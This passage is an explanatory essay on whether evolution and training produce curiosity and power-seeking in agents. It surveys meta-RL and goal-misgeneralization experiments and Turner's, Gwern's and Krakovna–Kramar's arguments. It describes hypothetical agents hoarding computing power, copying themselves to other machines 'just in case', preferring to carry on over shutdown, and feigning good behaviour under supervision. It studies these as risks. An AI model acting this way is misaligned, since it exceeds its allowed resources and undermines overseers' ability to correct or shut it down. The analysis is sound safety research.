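This first stage scored agents by the number of different squares they visited. It selected for exploration directly, so it is little evidence that selection would produce curiosity when exploration isn't itself rewarded. The later stages are more informative because they used task rewards. Alet and colleagues tested the 2,000 best programs from the grid on two control tasks, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a jointed arm. Programs that had done significantly well on the grid nearly always did well on these too.

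They also searched for the best way to combine the curiosity reward $i_t$ with the task reward $r_t$, judging the results on the landing task. The best of 2,500 candidates was

$$\hat r_t = \frac{\left(1+i_t-\frac{t}{T}\right)i_t+\frac{t}{T}\,r_t}{1+i_t}$$

where $T$ is the length of the agent's life. Suppose the curiosity reward stays at 0.1. At the start of life the agent receives 0.1 and nothing for the task. Halfway through, it receives about $0.05 + 0.45\,r_t$, and at the end about $0.01 + 0.91\,r_t$. Selection for task reward thus favoured an agent that is curious when young and mostly interested in the task when old, whereas the bird had to go on exploring all its life. The landing task doesn't change as the agent learns, but the worm keeps moving.

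Finally, Alet and colleagues tested the 16 best programs on two simulated walking robots. The table gives ranges of one standard deviation around the average reward per episode.

| Reward program | Four-legged robot | One-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random noise | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Found by the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Designed by researchers | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

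Curiosity clearly beat the uninformative rewards, but the comparison may overstate what curiosity adds. Every agent used the combination rule above, which gives the task reward almost no weight at first, so none of the agents in the first row received the full task reward from the start.

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a neural network to compute the internal reward from the agent's entire history, without predefined components. The agent started each life with a random policy and learned only from this reward. Zheng and colleagues then adjusted the network to increase the task reward that agents collected over their whole lives.

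In one test, the agent had a life of 200 episodes to find and revisit an invisible goal, which moved only between lives. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward going straight back to it. Agents learned faster with this reward than with the task reward alone or with a count bonus. The count bonus and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module both kept rewarding exploration after the agent had nothing useful left to find.

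Another test had three objects, each with a reward drawn at random at the start of the agent's life:

| Object | Possible task reward | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 to 1 | Try it early, then return if it is better than C |
| B | −0.5 to 0 | Avoid it |
| C | 0 to 0.5 | Try it early, then return if it is better than A |

An agent rewarded for information gain would also try to find out exactly how bad B was. The learned reward discouraged this, because B could never be the best choice. Selection here favoured something closer to the *value of information*, which is how much better an agent expects to do at its own goal after learning something. In a third test, the agent had to pick up a key before it could open any of the objects. The network learned to reward the agent for picking up the key, as the designer did in the corridor. Agents trained on the task reward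 alone never learned to open anything.

Selection can also act on behaviour directly, without using rewards. On the same tasks, Zheng and colleagues tested a method that passes on a trained policy, so each new agent already knows how to behave. This did better than passing on a reward, but the reward was more useful when the new agent differed from the old ones. After the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, the inherited policies did badly, while agents with the inherited reward could still learn what to do. Curiosity of this kind is therefore most useful when descendants have to learn for themselves because their bodies or surroundings have changed.

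Neither search establishes which kind of intrinsic reward is favoured by selection. Alet and colleagues' programs could not express rewards for learning progress or for discovering diverse skills, and Zheng and colleagues' networks are hard to classify. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) gives a reason to expect a mix of curiosity and empowerment, because curious agents are prone to the noisy-television problem, while empowerment-seeking agents often neglect how exploring might change their model of the world.

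### Curiosity in animals and people

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger, or from things an animal has learned to associate with meeting them. On that view, exploring is an instrumental goal that each animal learns to value because it has led to food. Singh and colleagues review several findings that don't fit this view. Monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles with no other reward, and will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it is useful. A learned association also fades if the food stops coming, but the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without being paired with food.

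The evidence therefore favours a built-in motive. The animal seems to value exploring for its own sake, even though natural selection produced the motive because of its effects. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes curiosity as the *proximate* cause of the behaviour and reproductive success as the *ultimate* cause. If conditions change, a drive that used to help the animal reproduce may do harm, and the animal will still have it.

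Singh and colleagues quote an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that reaches the same boundedness result from the theory of preferences instead of from simulated birds. A creature that fully understood its world would do best, in evolutionary terms, if it cared only about its number of descendants, but a creature without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate things such as food and sex.

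The animal experiments also give some idea of the downside of curiosity. Under certain conditions, hungry rats prefer exploring an unfamiliar space to eating, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. In the wild, a rat that explores instead of eating misses a meal and may face greater dangers than a shock.

A simple calculation shows when such a risk is worth taking. Suppose an animal finds 10 units of food a day where it lives. It can spend a day exploring, without eating, for a 1 in 10 chance of finding a place that gives 15 a day. The expected gain is half a unit for each day of life it has left, so it needs more than 20 days to make up for the 10 units it missed. If the trip also carries a 1 per cent risk of death, it needs about 25 days. At a 5 per cent risk, exploring is never worthwhile, however long the animal might otherwise live. Selection should therefore favour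 curiosity that is strongest in the young and weakest where exploring is dangerous. Alet and colleagues start from a similar hypothesis, that curiosity evolved to encourage exploration early in life.

The motive also has to suit how fast the world changes. In the box experiment, the boxes changed corners between lives but stayed in place during each life. If they had always been in the same corners, evolution could have built in the route. The sea squirt larva is an example from nature of the opposite extreme, because it has little left to learn once it has settled on its rock.

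The best evidence on empowerment in people comes from *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), a study of 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with four elements, which they can combine to create up to 720 objects. Their choices were partly in line with empowerment, because they preferred combinations that opened up more possibilities later.

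The sample is very large, and the game is a much richer setting than most laboratory tasks. But an object that can be used to make many others is also the best way to build a large collection, so a player who cared only about the size of the collection would choose it too. As with the robot and its key, the choice alone doesn't show whether the player wants options for their own sake. A failed combination also takes only a moment, so the game can't show how much people would give up for more options. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more of it. The frustration is some evidence that people care about control itself, but the better performance isn't, since a task is usually easier for someone with more control over it.

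### What one evolutionary history can show

Rats, monkeys and people are all curious, but they are not three independent cases, because they may have inherited much of their curiosity from shared ancestors. We also cannot rerun evolution to see how often capable animals would turn out incurious. The history of life shows that selection for reproduction can produce creatures that explore for the sake of exploring, but it gives little idea of how likely that was.

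It also can't separate curiosity from the other traits clever animals share, since they also get hungry, feel pain and mostly care for their young. Anyone who concludes from animals that a capable machine must be curious would have to explain why it needn't also get hungry. Simulations help because a researcher can change one thing at a time. When Sorg and colleagues let the simulated bird plan far enough ahead, the recency reward no longer made it more capable.

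Even if selection strongly tended to produce curious agents, that would not refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. How common such agents become depends on the conditions of selection. Every animal has to learn most of what it knows in its own lifetime, and so did the agents in nearly all of these experiments. A designer can copy what one system has learned into the next, which removes one of the main conditions that made curiosity advantageous on balance.

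## The objection that a good planner needs no curiosity

A reward for exploring helped the simulated bird because the bird planned badly and could not see, as the researchers could, that it should check the other corridors. Yudkowsky argues that a capable agent would see for itself when exploring is useful. He imagines someone objecting that a paperclip maker without "pure curiosity" would take no interest in electromagnetism, study only paperclips, and fall behind more curious agents. He replies that the objector is claiming to know a better policy for making paperclips than the agent does. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, an agent that plans at least as well as the objector will know that too, and will study it.

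Yudkowsky limits the claim to "at least some agent architectures", and to agents that can judge at least as well as we can how many extra paperclips a period of research would bring. The bird is not a counterexample, because its designers did know better than it did. But the argument gives no reason to think that an agent that plans worse than its designers could do without curiosity.

Nate Soares (2023), in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, points out that "curiosity" can mean something people enjoy and value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, or behaviour that helps them work out how the world works. He accepts that a capable AI will need the behaviour. It will probably have to notice when something surprises it and keep investigating until it has an explanation. But he denies that it must therefore value discovery for its own sake. Similarly,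 he argues that an AI can protect its own survival without fearing death.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), proposes that a superintelligence would most likely calculate the value of information rather than rely on curiosity. Human curiosity is a poor guide by comparison, since it draws people to useless puzzle games, and students often find the mathematics of lightning dull, though it is far more useful than stories about Thor. The supplement suggests that even an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation, but that seems likely only if the AI values curiosity only as a means to other goals. Elsewhere the supplement argues that an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning,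 an agent that valued discovery for its own sake would have a reason to keep valuing it.

The supplement also concedes that language models may end up with "some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal [final] values", as humans did. An AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own desires for information. So even if a capable agent doesn't need curiosity, training might still produce it.

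### What a fact is worth to a planner

The value of information compares how well an agent expects to do if it chooses after learning something with how well it expects to do if it chooses now. Let $a$ be an action, $o$ an answer the agent might get, and $U$ its payoff:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

For an agent that reasons correctly, the value of information is never negative, since the agent can ignore the answer. The resources used to get the answer are subtracted afterwards.

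Suppose a safe option pays 5, while a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The risky option is worth 4 on average, so a planner with no further information takes the safe one. For a price of 1, a perfect test will reveal what the risky option pays. If the answer is 10, the planner takes the risky option, and if not, it takes the safe one. Its expected payoff is now

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 5 = 7$$

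The information is worth 2, which is more than the penalty for testing, so the planner tests and expects 6 overall. It needs no interest in the answer for its own sake.

The table compares the value of several facts with the information gain from each.

| What the agent could find out | Value to the planner | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the risky option pays, if the chance is 0.4 | 2 | 0.97 |
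| Whether it pays, if the chance is 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Whether it pays, if the chance is 0.4 but the safe option pays 10 | 0 | 0.97 |
| How a fair coin landed, when nothing depends on it | 0 | 1.00 |

If learning a fact means giving up 1 unit of reward, the planner learns only the first. An agent rewarded only for information chooses the coin, which provides slightly more of it. A fact's value to the planner also depends on how often the planner can use it. If the planner faces the choice in the second row three times and the risky option stays the same, the test is worth 1.5, so the planner runs it.

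### Where the calculation gets hard

To find the exact value of an experiment, an agent has to work through every possible result and the best action after each one, which may be another experiment. With five actions and ten possible observations, there are 50 combinations for a single step and about $10^{17}$ possible sequences over ten steps. Any real agent has to take shortcuts, and a shortcut can make useful information look worthless.

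One shortcut in planning is to judge each experiment separately. Suppose a prize worth 10 is in the left box if two hidden coins match and in the right box if they differ. The agent can open only one box, but first it can pay 1 to look at either coin, or 2 to look at both. One coin alone gives no clue to where the prize is, so a planner that considers one look at a time won't pay for any. It guesses and gets 5 on average, when looking at both coins would have given it 10 for a cost of 2. An agent that also values each bit of information at more than 1 will look at both coins and find the prize, but it will be just as willing to pay to look at other coins that have nothing to do with the prize.

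An intrinsic reward can also lead an agent away from information it needs. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off a display. Play mode never reveals this, but keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours that respond partly to the agent's buttons. Agents rewarded for surprise or empowerment choose play mode, and so do agents with a count bonus if they run for long enough. If an agent's task depended on the alarm, even a rough estimate of the value of knowing whether it will ring would guide the agent better than any of these rewards.

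An agent often can't name the benefit of investigating something in advance. The supplement gives the example of an odd-looking patch of dirt, where a curious person might dig for no particular reason and find treasure. It argues that an agent can study past cases in which curiosity was useful and learn which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. Such an agent might always look into a strange squawk from the bathroom, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort. If two in every 1,000 such patches hid something worth 100, digging would be worth 0.2 on average, even if the agent couldn't predict what it would find. It should dig if the effort counts for 0.1 on the same scale, but not if it counts for 1.

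This works well once records exist, but somebody had to dig the first thousand patches without them. In unfamiliar surroundings the planner has to guess the rate, and a high guess will make it behave much like a curious agent. But if digging keeps turning up nothing useful, the planner lowers its estimate and stops, while an agent that wants to know what lies under each patch for its own sake still has a reason to dig.

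### Gwern's conditions for curiosity

In a comment on Soares's post, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, argues that training will produce curious behaviour, like any other behaviour, only where it increases reward. For curiosity to increase reward, the surroundings must be new enough that neither evolution nor earlier training could have supplied the answer, but not so unpredictable that learning is useless. The agent must be able to act on what it learns, which is why plants are never curious. It must also remember what it learned and live long enough to make up for the effort of learning it.

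Gwern's main example is play. A kitten has to learn to pounce because its mother can't pass on her trained brain, and her genes can't hold everything she learned. A robot cat could start with a copy of a fully trained network. It would then only need to adapt to the small differences in its own body, which he thinks might take seconds or minutes. Robots could also pool their experience, practise in simulation, and learn from human records, including years of video of people attempting foolish stunts.

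A population can even explore without any member valuing information. In *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, each agent draws one hypothesis at random from the population's shared beliefs and acts as if that hypothesis were certain. Gwern describes these agents as more like closed-minded fanatics than curious explorers. Suppose 1,000 robots face the same safe and risky options. About 400 will draw the hypothesis that the risky option yields 10, and take it. After one round, all 1,000 will know whether it does.

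Sharing reduces how much each agent has to explore, but that isn't enough if every agent explores badly. A lock that needs 30 correct presses of two buttons would take about a billion random attempts. A thousand robots pressing at random would still need about a million attempts each. Gwern says ε-greedy exploration works surprisingly well, which is true of many Atari games but not of *Montezuma's Revenge*. In such cases the population needs either a better way to explore or someone else's records.

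### Learning to explore from task reward alone

Researchers can test part of this dispute with *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to tackle a new one. If the agent attempts each task several times and its reward covers all the attempts, what it finds out early can increase its reward later, even without an added bonus for exploring.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) used conditions close to Gwern's in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They trained a small language model to choose among three levers with unknown chances of paying out, which is called a *bandit* problem. The levers stayed the same for a random number of episodes and then changed. The table gives total reward on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is always knowing the best lever.

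| Average episodes before the levers change | ε-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

With 30 episodes, the agent did better than two standard exploration rules, even though it was rewarded only for payouts. It also did better with more memory, scoring 0.55 when it could see its last 64 tokens (the units in which a language model reads text) and −0.05 when it could see only 32. The same pattern appeared on a small grid with hidden holes and a goal.

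Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration vanishes if tasks don't recur or the agent lacks memory, but the scores alone can't show that. If the levers change after every episode, what the agent learns in one is useless in the next, so its score would be near zero however much it explored. A safer conclusion is that exploration doesn't help under those conditions, as one would expect from the value of information.

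A larger limitation of this result as evidence against curiosity is that the agents didn't have to collect varied experience for themselves. They learned to explore without a bonus, but they learned from recordings of uniformly random actions, and each test also began with some random experience. Random actions quickly cover everything when there are only three levers, but they wouldn't in a large building.

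In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let agents gather their own experience. Their agent has up to three attempts at a puzzle or shopping task and writes notes to itself after each failure. An action earns credit for the reward from its own attempt, plus 0.6 times the reward from the next attempt and 0.36 times the reward from the one after that.

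This is enough to make exploration worthwhile. Suppose a safe strategy succeeds half the time on every attempt, but the agent learns nothing from it. An informative strategy succeeds only 40 per cent of the time on the first attempt, but if it fails, the agent learns enough to succeed 90 per cent of the time afterwards. Since the agent stops once it succeeds, the safe strategy is worth about 0.70 and the informative one about 0.74. An agent trained only on the first attempt would choose the safe strategy.

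The results show much the same trade-off. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts, compared with the best agent trained on separate attempts.

| Task and training | One attempt | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes), separate attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban, linked attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper, separate attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
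| Minesweeper, linked attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Web shopping, separate attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Web shopping, linked attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and web shopping, the agent gave up some success on the first attempt and gained much more by the third. The notes account for some of the gain. When the agent kept a record of past attempts but wrote no notes, it solved only 34.8 per cent of Sokoban puzzles, fewer than the agent trained on separate attempts. Both kinds of training used the same number of attempts, but linking the attempts roughly doubled the training time.

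A language model also starts with far more varied behaviour than an untrained network. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares two versions of a search agent. Both earned a reward for correct answers, and one also earned a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the same batch had found. The version without the bonus improved more. The comparison is weak because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps. But the proposed explanation is plausible: the novelty bonus had little to add because the model already produced 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem before this training.

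### How does an agent become a good planner?

One reader of Soares's post accepts that a superintelligence could produce curious behaviour through planning, but asks "how do you get there?" An agent can't rely on planning until it has learned to plan, and the reader expects curiosity to help it do so by giving it something to learn from when task rewards are scarce.

A further difficulty is that exploration helps only if the agent can use what it finds, and early in training it can't. Suppose the safe and risky options are available ten times in a row, with no test available, and the risky option either always yields 10 or always yields nothing. An agent that tries the risky option once and then always makes the right choice gets an expected total of $4 + 9 \times 7 = 67$, compared with 50 for always playing safe. A beginner that tries it once and then chooses at random gets only $4 + 9 \times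 4.5 = 44.5$. Exploring beats playing safe only if the agent acts correctly on what it found more than about 62 per cent of the time. Until then, training on total reward teaches it not to explore, and without exploring it gets no practice at using what it finds.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that an agent trained to maximise its total reward can learn not to explore. In their bandit task, one lever always paid 0.5, while the others paid 0 on average but usually included one that paid more than 0.5. They trained a standard meta-learning method, RL², to maximise its total over 100 pulls. In four of five training runs, it learned to pull only the safe lever and scored 50. The average over all five runs was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. When the safe lever paid nothing, RL² learned to explore and did well, though that version of the task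 offered less reward.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't cover these agents, because anyone watching could have described a better policy, and more training didn't lead the agents to it. Adding a curiosity bonus didn't reliably fix this either. Norman and Clune also tested HyperX, a method with a novelty bonus that fades to zero during training, in a dark grid where two thirds of the reward locations were harmful. HyperX moved around more than the other standard methods but failed to use what it found. It averaged −0.2, slightly worse than RL² at 0.2.

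Training two separate policies did work. In First-Explore, one policy only exploits, collecting as much reward as it can from what is already known. The other only explores, and training favours the exploring episodes that improve the exploiting policy's next result. The two are combined only after training, when the exploring policy runs for a fixed number of episodes before the exploiting policy takes over. This method scored 127.7 on the bandit task and 2.0 in the dark grid. In a maze where the standard methods mostly learned to stay put, it scored 0.47 out of a possible 0.64 or so.

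The exploring policy's incentive is close to the value of information, measured by trial instead of calculated. An irrelevant coin flip would earn it nothing, except by luck. So the reader is right that a beginner may need an incentive beyond its own total reward to explore, but the incentive that worked in this experiment still depended on the task. That incentive covers only one episode ahead, so the exploring policy could miss the value of a pair of coins that are useful only together. It also leaves out harm along the way, and Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trained like this might endanger people while trying out a recipe.

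Yudkowsky and Soares have the better argument when an agent already plans well and has good records of which discoveries proved useful. A final goal of learning would add little to its performance and would sometimes distract it. The replies are stronger when an agent starts with neither and must find its own data where rewards are rare or exploring hurts performance at first. Language-model agents fall between these cases because they start with an enormous record of human knowledge but may still have to explore when a problem is new to people too.

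Even where learning to plan requires an explorer, the resulting planner need not explore. First-Explore's exploiting policy benefits from the exploring policy's discoveries but has no incentive to make more. Designers could copy the exploiting policy and use it alone on any task where enough is already known. The exploring policy may differ, since Norman and Clune think that, with enough computing power and a suitable series of gradually harder tasks, First-Explore could develop "intrinsic motivations such as an analogue of curiosity".

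## How a useful means can become a goal in training

In the corridor example, a robot that planned its route and knew the cupboard was empty ignored the key unless it earned a reward for keys. A robot that learns by trial and error may go for the key anyway, even if it has only ever earned rewards for coins and prizes.

After enough trips to a full cupboard, such a robot estimates the return from the key's square at 5. If the cupboard was full throughout training, nothing in the training made this estimate depend on the cupboard's contents. Suppose somebody then empties the cupboard in plain view. The robot still estimates a return of 4.5 from going right and 1 from the coin, so it goes right and gets nothing. If it keeps learning, and corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error on each trip, it will make 15 wasted trips before it prefers the coin. If its designers have ended the training,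 it will keep fetching the key.

### Turner's argument for intrinsic power-seeking

Alex Turner's theorems on POWER are about agents that choose optimally. On the Alignment Forum, where he posts as TurnTrout, he argues that trained AI agents might seek power for its own sake, in addition to any instrumental reasons they have.

He starts by arguing that people train agents to complete tasks reliably without supervision, and that this training will reinforce whatever behaviour completes the tasks and make it more general. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open what the agent generalises. It could learn to get the resources a task needs, or to get resources whether or not a task needs them.

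Turner's next premises are that many tasks involve seeking power, and that the agent will complete them by seeking it. Power here includes the computing time an agent needs to run experiments, and the funds and strong bargaining position it needs to make money online. His argument requires assumptions only about the tasks people set, not about randomly chosen goals. How many of those tasks reward gathering more than the minimum is an empirical question that depends partly on whether designers penalize the agent for the resources it uses.

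If the premises so far hold, training will repeatedly reinforce actions that gain power. The last premise is that there is "a decent chance" that the reinforced circuits inside the network will come to prioritise power for the AI itself, and not just for its user. Turner has also made the stronger claim that this is likely. Most of the disagreement is about this step. Training strengthens the computation that led to a successful action, but different computations can lead to the same action. Suppose the rule "get more computing time" gives the right move in 98 tasks out of 100, while "get more computing time if the task needs it" gives the right move in all 100. The second rule does better in only two of the tasks, and the first may be easier to learn.

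*Instrumental convergence*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, warns against a similar inference. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but that doesn't mean passengers have a separate drive to buy tickets. Similarly, an agent that plans well could gather resources in task after task without coming to value them. Turner's premise is more plausible for an agent that acts partly on learned habits, like the robot that kept going for the key.

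Turner's examples range from wasteful to dangerous. A mildly affected agent reserves a little more computing time than it needs and bargains so hard that it damages useful relationships. Turner calls this closer to a statistical bias than to a plan. A badly affected agent copies itself to another group of computers "just in case" and reasons that this is best for the user. Neither agent needs a long-term scheme, and both might sincerely care about people.

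*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a different route. It argues that an advanced AI with a broad, misaligned goal would behave well under supervision to avoid penalties, and that the resulting reward would reinforce that goal. Power would remain a means to the misaligned goal.

Turner's reasoning also applies to knowledge. If tasks usually go better when an agent looks things up first, training will reinforce looking things up, and the agent may keep doing it even when the answer can't affect anything it does. This is more likely if looking things up barely reduced its reward during training.

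### Gwern's objection

Turner predicts that agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that in unfamiliar situations they will seek power in ways that don't seem to belong to a larger plan. In a comment on Turner's post, Gwern replies that he would expect both from ordinary convergent drives. He argues that an agent that has to handle all sorts of tasks should keep some savings and buy some spare computing power, even if it can't specify what it will need them for, and compares this to buying insurance.

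The arithmetic of insurance supports him. If a spare machine costs 2, and there is a 5 per cent chance of a failure that would cost 100 without the spare, buying it saves 5 on average. A sensible agent buys it, even though an observer will see it go unused 19 times out of 20.

Gwern also doubts that it matters whether some part of the agent "intrinsically" wants power, because at some level an agent has to stop deliberating and act. Even if we say that muscles intrinsically "want" to contract when a signal arrives, a person's movements still serve the person's purposes.

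Another reader asked Turner about this. According to that reader's paraphrase of his answer, Gwern had the idea backwards. On this account, the agent as a whole desires power because its circuits seek it without any wider plan requiring it. The circuits themselves are not small agents with their own desires. Gwern said he didn't understand this reply. Another commenter suggested a middle position, in which the agent gathers too much power because doing so has worked so often before.

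Gwern is right that Turner's two predictions, as stated, don't distinguish between the views. A better test would be to observe what the agent does when power stops being useful. The table lists learned habit as a third possibility because a habit doesn't have to be a plan or a final goal.

| Situation | Instrumental goal | Learned habit | Final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows the resource can no longer help | Stops gathering it | May continue if the surroundings look familiar | Continues |
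| Gathering costs more of the task reward than it brings | Stops | May continue until further training corrects it | Continues if it values the resource more than the lost reward |
| Someone blocks the usual way of getting it | Looks for another way if the resource is still useful | Probably stops | Looks for another way, useful or not |

If an agent bought a spare machine after finishing its work, knowing that nobody would run the system again, it would be hard to explain the purchase as prudence. But the machine might still serve some other, unknown goal. The test is cleaner in a world where the resource has only one use.

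### Keys without chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues built such a world in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), following a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. An agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches and uses up one key to open each chest. Only opening chests earns a reward.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The team trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different mazes. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, and its average reward was much lower than in the training mazes.

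Collecting spare keys only slightly reduced the discounted reward the agent was trained to maximise. Training discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 50-step detour reduced the value of the last chest by only about 5 per cent. The screen showed the keys the agent was carrying in the top right corner, and occasionally the agent did much worse by spending the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures while chests remained unopened.

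An agent that wanted to own keys would have no reason to chase ones it already owned. The network had no memory and chose each action from the current image, so it may have learned little more than to move towards anything that looked like a key. The experiment is good evidence that training can leave an agent pursuing a means that is no longer useful, but weaker evidence that the agent had acquired a final goal. Its behaviour best fits the middle column of the table above.

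Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that an agent's behaviour can diverge from its own estimates of value. They trained an agent on *CoinRun*, a game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin, and always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. They then made the end wall passable. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimate just in front of the wall. But the part that chooses actions kept the agent moving through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. This fits Turner's suggestion that a reinforced behaviour can continue without an overall assessment that calls for it.

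In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how much contrary experience would correct the agent, using small agents on a 15-by-15 grid. Most of the training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests. The rest had 10 keys and 3 chests, and so penalised an agent that collected too many keys. With standard training, the agents kept overcollecting until about 10 per cent of the mazes were of the second kind. In a simpler task, where a mouse had to learn to go to some cheese instead of the dish the cheese usually lay on, about 1 per cent was enough.

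Rare counterexamples have little effect because they barely change the average reward. If overcollecting loses 30 per cent of the reward in one maze out of a hundred, it lowers the average by only 0.3 per cent, and training may never remove a loss that small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as nearly optimal if the share of such mazes is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

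The proposed remedy is to keep training the agent on mazes where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. In theory, an ideal version of this method always prevents the failure. In practice, when a program calculated the best possible score exactly, the most flexible version worked even if mazes with spare keys were extremely rare. But the method did worse than standard training when it had to estimate that score from the agent's past results. The agent had seldom done well in mazes with so few chests, so the estimates for those mazes were too low.

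There is no reason to expect the same thresholds in a large language model, but the experiments suggest checking how often gathering extra resources loses reward during its training. A designer can make such cases common by subtracting reward when an agent uses computing time. Turner thinks correcting agents by their results has a limit, because an agent that gains power for its user may take exactly the same actions as one that gains it for itself. He would like to base feedback partly on the activity inside the network.

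### Does training remove the incentive to avoid shutdown?

The theorems on POWER treat all reshufflings of an agent's rewards as equally likely, but training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the incentive to keep options open remains after training has ruled those goals out. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training. In *CoinRun*, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one goal from this set and is equally likely to learn any of them.

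The agent then enters a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. It can shut down, which gives it the shutdown state's reward once, or it can carry on. Suppose carrying on leads to a room where it can stay indefinitely. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying is worth ten times the room's reward per step. If the reward is 30 for shutdown and 2 per step for the room, shutdown is better, by 30 to 20. If the rewards are swapped, staying is better, by 300 to 2. The agent saw neither state in training, so both goals fit its training equally well.

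With nine such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least 90 per cent of the compatible goals favour carrying on. In general, with $n$ places that a sufficiently patient agent can keep returning to, the share is at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The formula gives only a minimum share. With one room and independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that minimum is 50 per cent, but the true share is 95 per cent.

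The proof works because training places no restriction on the rewards of unseen states. Real networks, however, generalise from familiar features to unfamiliar situations, which is how an agent comes to seek surplus keys. The theorem as stated would also not apply if developers included shutdown in the training. It requires that no reward is negative, since an agent that lost reward at every step might prefer to shut down.

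Krakovna and Kramar describe most of their assumptions as simplifications they would like later work to relax. Tarsney, who counts their paper among the power-seeking theorems, thinks results with substantial assumptions about goals or environments can give only limited support to the convergence thesis. The agent in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem carries on as a means to more expected reward, so the theorem doesn't bear on whether an agent would come to value survival or power for its own sake.

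### The limits that come with an instrumental goal

The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that instrumental goals are a different and friendlier kind of thing than final ones. Their example is someone who needs cocoa powder for a cake. That person won't wreck the kitchen to get it, or spend the money meant for eggs, because either would spoil the cake. The goal of getting cocoa therefore includes an unstated requirement not to make the other steps harder. Similarly, they argue, a restaurant chef who cares about the business's success has reason not to get in the way of colleagues.

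Wentworth and Lorell hope that many different final goals would impose roughly the same limits on the steps towards them. An agent that kept to those limits might behave much like a *corrigible* agent, one that doesn't resist correction by people. On this view, Turner's scenario matters because a means loses its limits when it becomes a final goal. An agent that collects keys only to open chests stops when it has enough, but one that wants keys for their own sake has no such reason to stop.

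Human goals often fall somewhere between a means and an end in itself. Someone may start selling pies for money, come to enjoy it for its own sake, and still give it up if it stops paying. A trained agent could have goals like this too, as long as it keeps learning after training or can notice when a habit no longer helps.

The limits protect only what the agent's final goal requires. A paperclip maker gathering steel would avoid damaging its clip machines, but would spare a hospital only if destroying it made paperclips harder to produce. Acquiring resources is also a convergent drive, so the shared limits could either restrain an agent or merely make it more efficient, depending on how much its plans rely on people's cooperation.

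## Option-seeking and information-seeking in language-model agents

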